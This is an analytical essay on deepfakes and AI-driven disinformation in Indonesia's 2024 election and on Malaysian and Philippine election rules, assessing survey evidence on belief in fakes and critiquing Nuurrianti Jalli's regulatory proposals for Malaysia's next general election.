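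Jalli and Wihardja also report that 60% to 75% of respondents "could identify" the deepfakes. The two "doubtful" figures in the table fall in this range, so this most likely includes everyone who gave that answer. But people can doubt that a speech took place without recognising a deepfake. They might know that Prabowo does not give speeches in Arabic, or become suspicious because an interviewer asks if a video is real. The published questions also include no genuine clip for comparison, which makes it hard to tell people who can spot a fake from people who doubt most political videos.

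Muhtadi and Wihardja put the survey numbers under the heading "Low Exposure, Low Impact", while Jalli and Wihardja call the share of believers "not insignificant". In an electorate of 205 million, 18.6% is about 38 million people, which is a large audience for one fake. But the survey did not ask whether a clip had changed anyone's vote, so neither figure measures the most important kind of impact.

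### Selective exposure and selective belief

Muhtadi and Wihardja tested two ideas to find out who believed the fakes. The first, selective exposure, is that people seek out information that suits their candidate and avoid the rest. The second, selective belief, is that people accept or reject the claims they see according to whom they support.

In both rounds, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each candidate. The researchers used the November ratings to predict what people said about the deepfakes in February. In simplified form, their model for belief is:

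log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × Anies + b₂ × Prabowo + b₃ × Ganjar + controls

Here p is the probability that a person believes the clip, the names stand for the three ratings, and the controls are sex, age, income, education and religion. The model gives an odds ratio for each candidate. If the ratio for Anies were 0.9, each extra point of support for him would lower the odds of believing the clip by 10%.

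The clearest result is that people who leaned towards Anies were less likely to believe the Paloh recording, a finding statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Supporters of Anies and Ganjar also seemed less likely to believe the Arabic video, but this was significant only at the 85% level, which is weak evidence. Prabowo's supporters were neither more nor less likely than others to believe the video.

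Selective exposure had less support. The only significant result on exposure was that Ganjar's supporters were less likely to have seen the Arabic video, which does not show that they avoided it. The video was aimed at Muslim voters, and Muhtadi and Wihardja suggest that Ganjar's more pluralist supporters may get their information from different circles.

The pattern was stronger when the researchers used the February ratings instead. With these ratings, Prabowo's supporters were more likely to have seen both clips and to believe the Arabic one. But respondents gave the ratings in the same interview as their answers about the deepfakes, so a fake could have influenced the rating as easily as the other way round.

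The November ratings rule this out for the Paloh recording, which spread in January. They are less helpful for the Arabic video, because some respondents could have seen it before they gave their first rating. Muhtadi and Wihardja cite a communications ministry notice that labelled the video a hoax on 9 November, eight days before the first interviews.

The main analysis found only that people tend to reject a deepfake that hurts their own side. If so, a deepfake attack may be least effective on the target's supporters, the people it would need to win over. Jalli and Wihardja go further than this finding supports when they write that people are more likely to encounter and believe deepfakes that favour their candidate, and that deepfakes could therefore polarise society further.

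Claims that did not involve AI divided voters more clearly. One was that nepotism had influenced the Constitutional Court when it let Gibran Rakabuming Raka, then 36, run as Prabowo's vice president despite the minimum age of 40. Gibran is the son of Joko Widodo, who was president at the time, and the chief justice was Gibran's uncle. About 48% of respondents had heard the nepotism claim, roughly twice as many as had encountered either deepfake, and 31% believed it. Anies's supporters were more likely to believe it, and Prabowo's were less likely. Muhtadi and Wihardja think deepfakes may have divided people less because the technology was still crude, and they expect that to change.

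### TikTok and Prabowo's new image

The survey could not measure the effect of the cartoons because they made no claims for voters to believe or doubt. Jalli discussed that effect in Fulcrum's *How TikTok’s Visual Politics Shaped Indonesia’s 2024 Election* (2025), with Ningtyas and Yearry Panji Setianto, a journalism scholar at Universitas Multimedia Nusantara.

They argue that TikTok's recommendations favour funny or touching clips over policy, because viewers like, share and comment on them more. Prabowo's team supplied many such clips, including videos of him dancing and playing with his cat. It also gave supporters AI tools to make their own. One app, which put users into a picture with the candidates, was used over 2.5 million times in six weeks. The resulting posts looked like a spontaneous movement and gave TikTok more to recommend. Many of the viewers were too young to remember Suharto's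 rule or Prabowo's part in it.

Jalli and her co-authors explain well why the campaign suited TikTok. Their evidence that it changed minds is weaker, because it consists largely of counts of views, uses and followers. Someone who made a selfie with Prabowo may already have supported him. The app also required personal details, which a campaign could use for micro-targeting, but they present this only as a possibility.

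They also argue that cheerful content drew attention away from Prabowo's past. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that he spoke during a televised debate about the abduction of activists in 1997–98, and that clips of his answers to such questions circulated widely on TikTok. The subject did reach the platform, though often in a version that suited him.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Zooming in on the digital aspects of the Indonesian elections 2024* cites a poll in which 53% of voters named television as a main source of social and political information and only 26% named TikTok. In *Power of Visual Social Media and Youth in the 2024 Presidential Election*, Okamoto, Yagi and colleagues (2024) still consider TikTok's role conspicuous, especially for younger voters. Jalli and her co-authors similarly say that no platform dominated in every age group and that TikTok stood out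 among people aged 15 to 24.

The best evidence that light entertainment can shift political views comes from the United States. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment that asked people to follow particular online creators during the 2024 elections. People who followed mostly apolitical creators did not see the content as political, but their policy preferences still moved to the left. This makes the argument about Prabowo more plausible. However, TikTok users come across campaign clips without being asked to follow anyone, and a shift in policy preferences is different from warming to a former general because of a cartoon.

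### How much difference AI made

Prabowo was the favourite before the campaign period began, which weakens Rappler's post-election claim that his "AI-fueled reputation" had finally won him the presidency. Sastramidjaja and Alauddin note that pollsters gave him around 40% before that period, well ahead of his rivals, and over 50% by February. In the ISEAS survey in November, respondents' average likelihood of voting for him was 6.8 out of 10, against 5.6 for Ganjar and 5.4 for Anies. He did not need AI to become the favourite, though it could have contributed to his later rise, and some AI material was circulating before the official campaign.

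Prabowo had other advantages. Ningtyas told Rappler that President Widodo had abused his power to help his son's ticket, and that schools had taught young people too little about Prabowo's record. Jalli, Ningtyas and Setianto call Widodo's endorsement "critical". Prabowo had also hired the digital team that had helped Widodo win twice. Nobody can tell from the election result alone how much the cartoons contributed.

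The ISEAS survey could have come closer to measuring whether the deepfakes changed preferences, because it recorded the same people's preference ratings before the campaign and near its end. Muhtadi and Wihardja used those ratings to explain belief in the deepfakes, but they do not report whether ratings changed more among people who had seen a fake than among people who had not. Even that comparison would have been imperfect, since the two groups differ in other ways.

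Writing about the 2016 US election, Jalli and Sagun-Trajano claimed that propaganda had "demonstrably shifted voter attitudes and turnout". Jalli was more cautious six months later. ISEAS's *Hybrid Seminar on "Disinformation and Misinformation in Election Campaigns in Southeast Asia"* (2024) reports her view, based on research on Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia, that AI-related misinformation was an emerging issue but "had yet to become dominant". At the same event, Masato Kajimoto of the University of Hong Kong questioned how much misinformation of any kind affects events, and asked for more attention to the prejudices that lead people to believe it.

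Her cautious statement fits the research better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites 59 randomised experiments on political advertising, which found small effects regardless of the message or who sent it. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfakes came from accounts with little visibility and reached few people. The few that looked plausible were the greater danger. In Indonesia, however, the best-known fakes did reach a mass audience, and a senior party official posted one of them himself. The Canadian finding is therefore a poor guide to how far a deepfake can spread in Indonesia, but there is no evidence from either country that deepfakes changed many votes.

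Jalli and Wihardja mainly expected chatbots to talk to voters one on one, adapt to each person and collect information along the way. The evidence of persuasion is much stronger for this use of AI. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which nearly 77,000 people had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also examined effects on people's likelihood of voting and their choice of candidate. By June 2026, AI was more persuasive than human experts in text conversations, according to the title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

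The main reason to be careful about applying these experiments to a campaign is that participants had agreed to take part. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in real politics. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot for up to 500 seconds about the minimum wage or college tuition for immigrants. Few voters would talk to a party's chatbot for eight minutes just to hear its arguments. In Malaysia, Anwar's PMX AI may draw people into conversation more easily, because they can open it for help with a government service and end up talking to a politician's AI double.

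## Her case against broad fake-news laws and the election rules she proposes

Jalli wants new rules for AI in elections, but she is wary of broad laws against false content. In *AI, disinformation, and democracy in Malaysia*, Jalli (2025) criticises the Anti-Fake News Act 2018 and a 2021 emergency ordinance. Both defined fake news broadly, and she writes that their political use raised serious concerns about free expression. Malaysia has repealed both, but she sees similar dynamics under older laws, including the Sedition Act, the Defamation Act and the Communications and Multimedia Act.

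### What the fake-news laws covered

ARTICLE 19's *Malaysia* (2021), a legal analysis by a group that campaigns for free expression, sets out the wording of both laws. The 2018 Act covered any news, information, data or report that was "wholly or partly false". The ordinance copied this almost word for word but confined it to Covid-19 and the proclamation of emergency. Anyone who spread such content could go to prison for up to three years if it was likely to cause "fear or alarm", and sharing another person's post could count as spreading it. Under this wording, someone could commit a crime by sharing a worrying but mostly accurate article with one wrong figure. Unlike the 2018 Act, the ordinance did not require malice.

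The ordinance also let a police officer order the removal of a post within 24 hours, without going to court. Anyone "affected" by a publication could ask a court to remove it, and the court could order this without hearing the publisher.

Parliament had repealed the 2018 Act in October 2019. In March 2021, while Parliament was suspended under the emergency, the Perikatan Nasional government brought much of it back through an ordinance that made it an offence to spread partly false claims about the emergency. By June, police had opened at least 21 investigations, and two people faced charges over claims about Covid-19 and vaccines. ARTICLE 19's analysis is therefore stronger evidence that a government could use the ordinance against its critics than that the Perikatan Nasional government did so.

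Two cases from the same months support Jalli's point about older laws, since neither required a fake-news law. ARTICLE 19 describes arrests of dissidents under laws like the Sedition Act, and cites the artist Fahmi Reza, who was arrested over a Spotify playlist mocking a tweet by the queen. In February 2021 the Federal Court convicted the news site Malaysiakini of contempt over five comments its readers had posted.

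### Indonesia's planned bill

Indonesia's government has been considering such a law. Lai (2026) reports in *Planned bill on anti-disinformation, foreign propaganda draws criticism* that President Prabowo told the Law Ministry to start drafting a bill against disinformation and foreign propaganda. Yusril Ihza Mahendra, the coordinating minister for law, said false information about Indonesia's development had become propaganda "aimed at discrediting us". A background paper for the bill calls existing rules fragmented and proposes regulating platforms and organised actors, such as paid buzzers, rather than individuals.

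The paper also argues that Indonesia's law on electronic information has no way of dealing with influence operations run from abroad, according to Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne site. The site's article is sceptical because Indonesia already has at least three laws it can use against disinformation, and because studies have found that powerful people with influence over the state run such campaigns themselves. Prabowo suggested that foreign powers were behind the nationwide protests of August 2025. According to the article, the likely targets include news outlets and NGOs with foreign grants, international organisations, and Indonesians abroad who criticise the government.

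That list is speculative, because the ministry had not yet written the bill. The bill was not among the 67 priority bills for 2026 or the 198 due for discussion before 2029, though the president could push it forward.

Targeting paid buzzers is narrower than punishing anything "partly false". But some Indonesian buzzers work for people close to ministers, so the government would have to enforce the law against its own side. Jalli's worry about political use of the law would remain even if its terms were tightly defined.

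### Rules for campaigns

Jalli made most of her proposals in 2024, several with co-authors. In Fulcrum, she and Maria Monica Wihardja proposed requiring campaigns to label AI-generated political content and advertisements. They also wanted rules for everyone in the supply chain of manipulated content, from the "seeders" who create it to the "spreaders" who pass it on.

Jalli and Khairy Jamaluddin, a former health minister, propose that Malaysia's Election Commission set rules for how parties use AI and limit the use of personal data for targeted messages. Parties that broke the limits would face penalties of up to RM1 million and three years in prison under the Personal Data Protection Act. However, the Act covers data in commercial transactions, so it is doubtful how far it applies to party campaigns.

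The limits would also miss some of the people who target voters. The operation that Anthropic disrupted had links to a commercial seller, and sorting voters by constituency may not require data about named people. A rule for parties would matter more for Anwar's PMX AI, which gathers voters' views.

### Rules for platforms

Jalli argued in July 2024 that self-regulation had failed. She suggested large fines for platforms that repeatedly fail to enforce their own policies. Regulators could also make companies spend a set share of revenue on moderators who know the local languages and cultures. Independent auditors could test how platforms moderate posts and approve advertisements.

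She had a good example of what an audit can find. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted 20 advertisements containing election falsehoods, such as a wrong polling date. TikTok failed to catch 90% of them, while YouTube and Facebook blocked most. A test like this is inexpensive and lets outsiders compare companies. But half the advertisements were in English and half in Spanish, so more spending on Iban or Javanese would not have helped TikTok catch them.

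A company facing fines is more likely to delete a lawful post than to defend it, a drawback ARTICLE 19 identified in the 2021 ordinance. Auditors could reduce this risk by counting wrongful removals as well as missed falsehoods. Jalli and Jamaluddin do ask platforms to explain each removal, which would help users notice mistakes.

Jalli would also reconsider the laws that shield platforms from liability if evidence shows that their algorithms systematically amplify hate or disinformation. This basis for liability is narrower than the one used against Malaysiakini, because it depends on what a company's software promotes and not just on what a user wrote. Proving such amplification would require data that the companies hold, so Jalli and Wihardja want researchers to have more access to platforms' data and algorithms. TikTok's limits on data collection had already hampered the Centre for Independent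 Journalism in GE15.

Smaller countries could give such demands more force by acting together. Jalli suggests common standards across ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, but admits that its members' political systems make broad agreement difficult. She would start with child protection, online exploitation and violent extremism, which leaves election disinformation for later. In an article listed on her Fulcrum contributor page, *Nuurrianti Jalli*, she and Wihardja have since called for regional regulation of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) on social media.

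### What the state would support

Few of Malaysia's fact-checkers check politicians. Sebenarnya.my and MyCheck told Jalli and Jamaluddin that they do not cover political content. JomCheck, an alliance of academics, media and civil society groups founded in 2022, covered it during GE15 but attracted little attention online. It also depends on grants, and one of its main founders is the National University of Malaysia, whose staff are not allowed to make public statements that could embarrass the government.

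Jalli and Jamaluddin want an independent body that checks social media posts and candidates' statements all year. It would work with the Election Commission, civil society and scholars. They leave open who would pay for it, a serious gap given their criticism of JomCheck's funding.

They also want public and private grants for Malaysian start-ups to build fact-checking tools that work in local languages and dialects. Such tools could transcribe, translate and search, but people would still have to judge disputed claims. AI also works less well in smaller languages, where fact-checkers most need help.

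Their last main proposal is to teach media literacy from primary school to university, and in community centres for older people. Writing for RSIS, Jalli and Karryl Sagun-Trajano similarly suggested training people in libraries to understand AI. These programmes may be worthwhile, but most of today's primary pupils will be too young to vote in GE16.

### The plan for GE16

Writing in Fulcrum in July 2026, Jalli set out a shorter plan for Malaysia's next election. Malaysian campaigns last about two weeks, so she wanted rules in place before one begins. The Election Commission and MCMC would jointly require campaigns to disclose AI-generated or AI-manipulated material. A public channel would let voters and parties report suspected deepfakes during the campaign. The government would also examine whether the Election Offences Act 1954 should cover malicious impersonation with AI, which the Act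 does not expressly mention.

She argues that other laws do not fill this gap. The Online Safety Act 2025 and the Communications and Multimedia Act let officials act only after unlawful content appears. The Cybercrime Bill 2026 covers deepfakes, but prosecutors would have to prove intent, purpose and consequence, which is hard in two weeks.

The commission can enforce the disclosure rule's labelling requirement against official campaigns because it can identify them. Someone who posts a deceptive clip from an anonymous account will not label it, and the reporting channel is the only part of the plan that could deal with that clip before polling day.

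### A fake clip 48 hours before polling

Suppose voters go to the polls on Saturday. On Thursday morning, a video appears on TikTok in which a Sarawak candidate seems to tell her supporters, in Iban, that she has withdrawn from the race.

Her party reports it through the channel. Staff save the video, the account name, the time of posting and the file's metadata, which records how and when it was made. They need to save these quickly because the uploader may delete the post, and investigators may need the evidence after the election.

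Fact-checkers then have to establish whether the candidate withdrew and whether someone used AI to make the video. She can easily answer the first question herself. The second may take longer, but fact-checkers can publish the correction before they answer it. A clip of her insulting Islam at a private meeting would be much harder to check, because she might have no way to prove that the meeting never happened.

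If the checkers conclude that the clip is fake, TikTok adds an emergency label and officials publish a correction, ideally in Iban too. By then people may have forwarded the video on WhatsApp, where TikTok's label will not appear, so the public correction would have to reach voters who saw it there.

The plan doesn't settle who decides that the clip is misleading, though Jalli herself asks whether it should be the Election Commission or MCMC. Her reporting channel includes both, along with platforms, fact-checkers and political parties, but gives nobody the final say. If the rival party insists that the video is real, TikTok may wait for an official instruction while the two agencies wait for each other. Jalli criticised overlapping mandates in 2025, and her plan could create another.

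Both choices have problems. MCMC already asks platforms to remove content, but it answers to the communications minister, who will probably be a candidate. The Election Commission is the more natural judge of an election dispute, but it would need staff who can examine video at short notice.

A wrong decision could also hurt voters. If the recording were genuine and the candidate called it a deepfake, a warning label would discredit true information just before the vote. Jalli's plan has no deadline, standard of proof or appeal. At a minimum, it needs one named decision-maker and a way to reverse a mistake within hours.

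### Do her limits meet her own objection?

Jalli's paper with Jamaluddin is hard to reconcile with her criticism of the fake-news laws. It calls for stricter penalties and faster legal action against people who deliberately spread falsehoods and inflammatory rhetoric. To show how slow the courts are, it cites a defamation case that Dzulkefly Ahmad, a former health minister, brought against Najib Razak in 2021. The trial was not due to start until June 2024.

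The paper contrasts this with Meta, which quickly restored Anwar's posts about the killing of a Hamas leader after Malaysian officials complained. Meta said it had removed them by mistake. The episode shows that platforms can act fast, but Meta was responding to a prime minister's office about his own posts, and an opposition candidate could not count on the same treatment.

Jalli and Jamaluddin want the law to protect free expression, and they say moderation rules must be "narrowly tailored" to specific harms "as defined by established laws". Their focus on deliberate falsehood would restore the test of intent that the 2021 ordinance dropped. But Jalli also objects to the 2018 Act, which required malice.

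The phrase "established laws" is the bigger weakness. The laws they list as available against disinformation include the Sedition Act and the Communications and Multimedia Act, both of which Jalli criticised the following year. A platform could follow their guidance exactly and still remove satire because the Sedition Act prohibits it. The limits would restrain companies that go beyond the law, but not a government with a broad law. In 2025 Jalli called for Malaysia to consolidate its existing laws, which would help with this problem only if Parliament also narrowed them.

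Her 2026 plan comes closer to meeting the objection, because an official applying a disclosure rule mainly needs to know whether a campaign used AI, not whether its message is true. Jalli says the aim is to keep voters from being misled about where political material comes from and whether it is authentic, not to police "every meme, parody or routine edit".

The possible new offence is riskier because it could cover deepfakes that "misrepresent opponents", a description a hostile official might apply to any satirical video. The Cybercrime Bill is slow to use because it requires proof of intent and consequence, but that requirement also protects satirists. Parliament could keep it for criminal cases and use labels and corrections for urgent ones.

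### The Philippine rule in practice

Jalli calls Resolution 11064, the Philippine rule for the 2025 elections, a "tested template". The country's Commission on Elections issued it in September 2024. Arizona State University's *Country Profile* traces the resolution to the spread of AI-generated content in the 2022 presidential election. Galaura (2024) reported that, during consultations, a lawyer from an election-monitoring group urged the commission to require transparency instead of regulating content.

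The resolution requires audio material to include a clear spoken disclosure of AI use at the beginning and the end, according to the Daily Tribune (2024). If the commission's task force finds undisclosed AI in campaign material on social media, the candidate or party and their social media managers must explain why they should not face a complaint. The commission set up the task force in 2023 to combat disinformation, according to the resolution's preamble (COMELEC, 2024). The Philippine rule therefore makes a single body responsible for acting on violations, which Jalli's plan does not.

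Civil society groups objected to parts of the resolution, including a requirement to register online campaign accounts. In November 2024 the commission exempted private individuals and organisations, as The Manila Times' *Comelec amends guidelines on use of social media* (2024) reports. The exemption protected ordinary supporters but also made it easier for someone running anonymous accounts to pass as one.

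There is little evidence about the results. In *Philippines Introduces New Guidelines on AI and Social Media Use*, BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, describes enforcement as uneven and says the commission struggled to track covert uses of AI. It mentions several formal complaints, mostly against local candidates accused of using bots or fake accounts. Those complaints reveal little about whether campaigns labelled their AI material or whether voters noticed the labels. Jalli acknowledges that enforcement was imperfect, so "tested" is best read as meaning that a country has tried the rule, not that it worked.

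### Malaysian law in December 2026

Malaysia still had no AI Governance Act in early December 2026. In June, Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo described the planned bill as a preventive layer on top of existing laws against deepfakes (The Star, *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind*, 2026). By September he expected to bring it to Parliament no later than the first quarter of 2027 (The Star, *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027*, 2026). In October he gave the timing as early 2027 (The Star, *Gobind*, 2026).

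On 24 November he told Parliament that the bill would create a system for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Such a system could help the government spot patterns of misuse, but it is not a procedure for correcting a fake before polling day. Jalli wrote in July that Malaysia had announced no election-specific rules for AI, and the country does not appear to have announced any since.

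Campaigns are already using AI. Zainul (2026), in *Preparing for election campaigns in the age of AI*, saw the Johor and Negeri Sembilan state elections in July and August as a chance to prepare for the general election. Johor's campaigns used AI heavily for posters and memes, according to The Star's *AI hits the campaign trail* (2026). This complicates a disclosure rule. Jalli does not want to police every meme, so the Election Commission would need to say which ones require a label.

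MCMC already gets deepfakes removed under general powers. Platforms took down 13,883 deepfakes or manipulated images at its request between January 2024 and October 2026, according to The Star's *13,883 deepfake content items removed, 61 cases of AI misuse being probed* (2026). Berita Harian's *713 kandungan imej deepfake babit pemimpin parti politik M’sia diturunkan penyedia khidmat* (2026) reports 713 removals involving party leaders from January 2025 to mid-September 2026. The periods differ, but party leaders seem to account for a small part of the total. A breakdown by party would help show whether the regulator protects government and opposition politicians equally.

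Politicians may now push for something broader than Jalli's plan. The Straits Times reports that after Anthropic disclosed the operation against Malaysian voters, Barisan Nasional and the youth wing of one of its parties called for stronger laws against AI-driven disinformation and electoral manipulation. Barisan Nasional was in power when Malaysia passed the Anti-Fake News Act. GE16 is not due until February 2028, which leaves time to write narrow rules, but an early election could come before even the general AI law.
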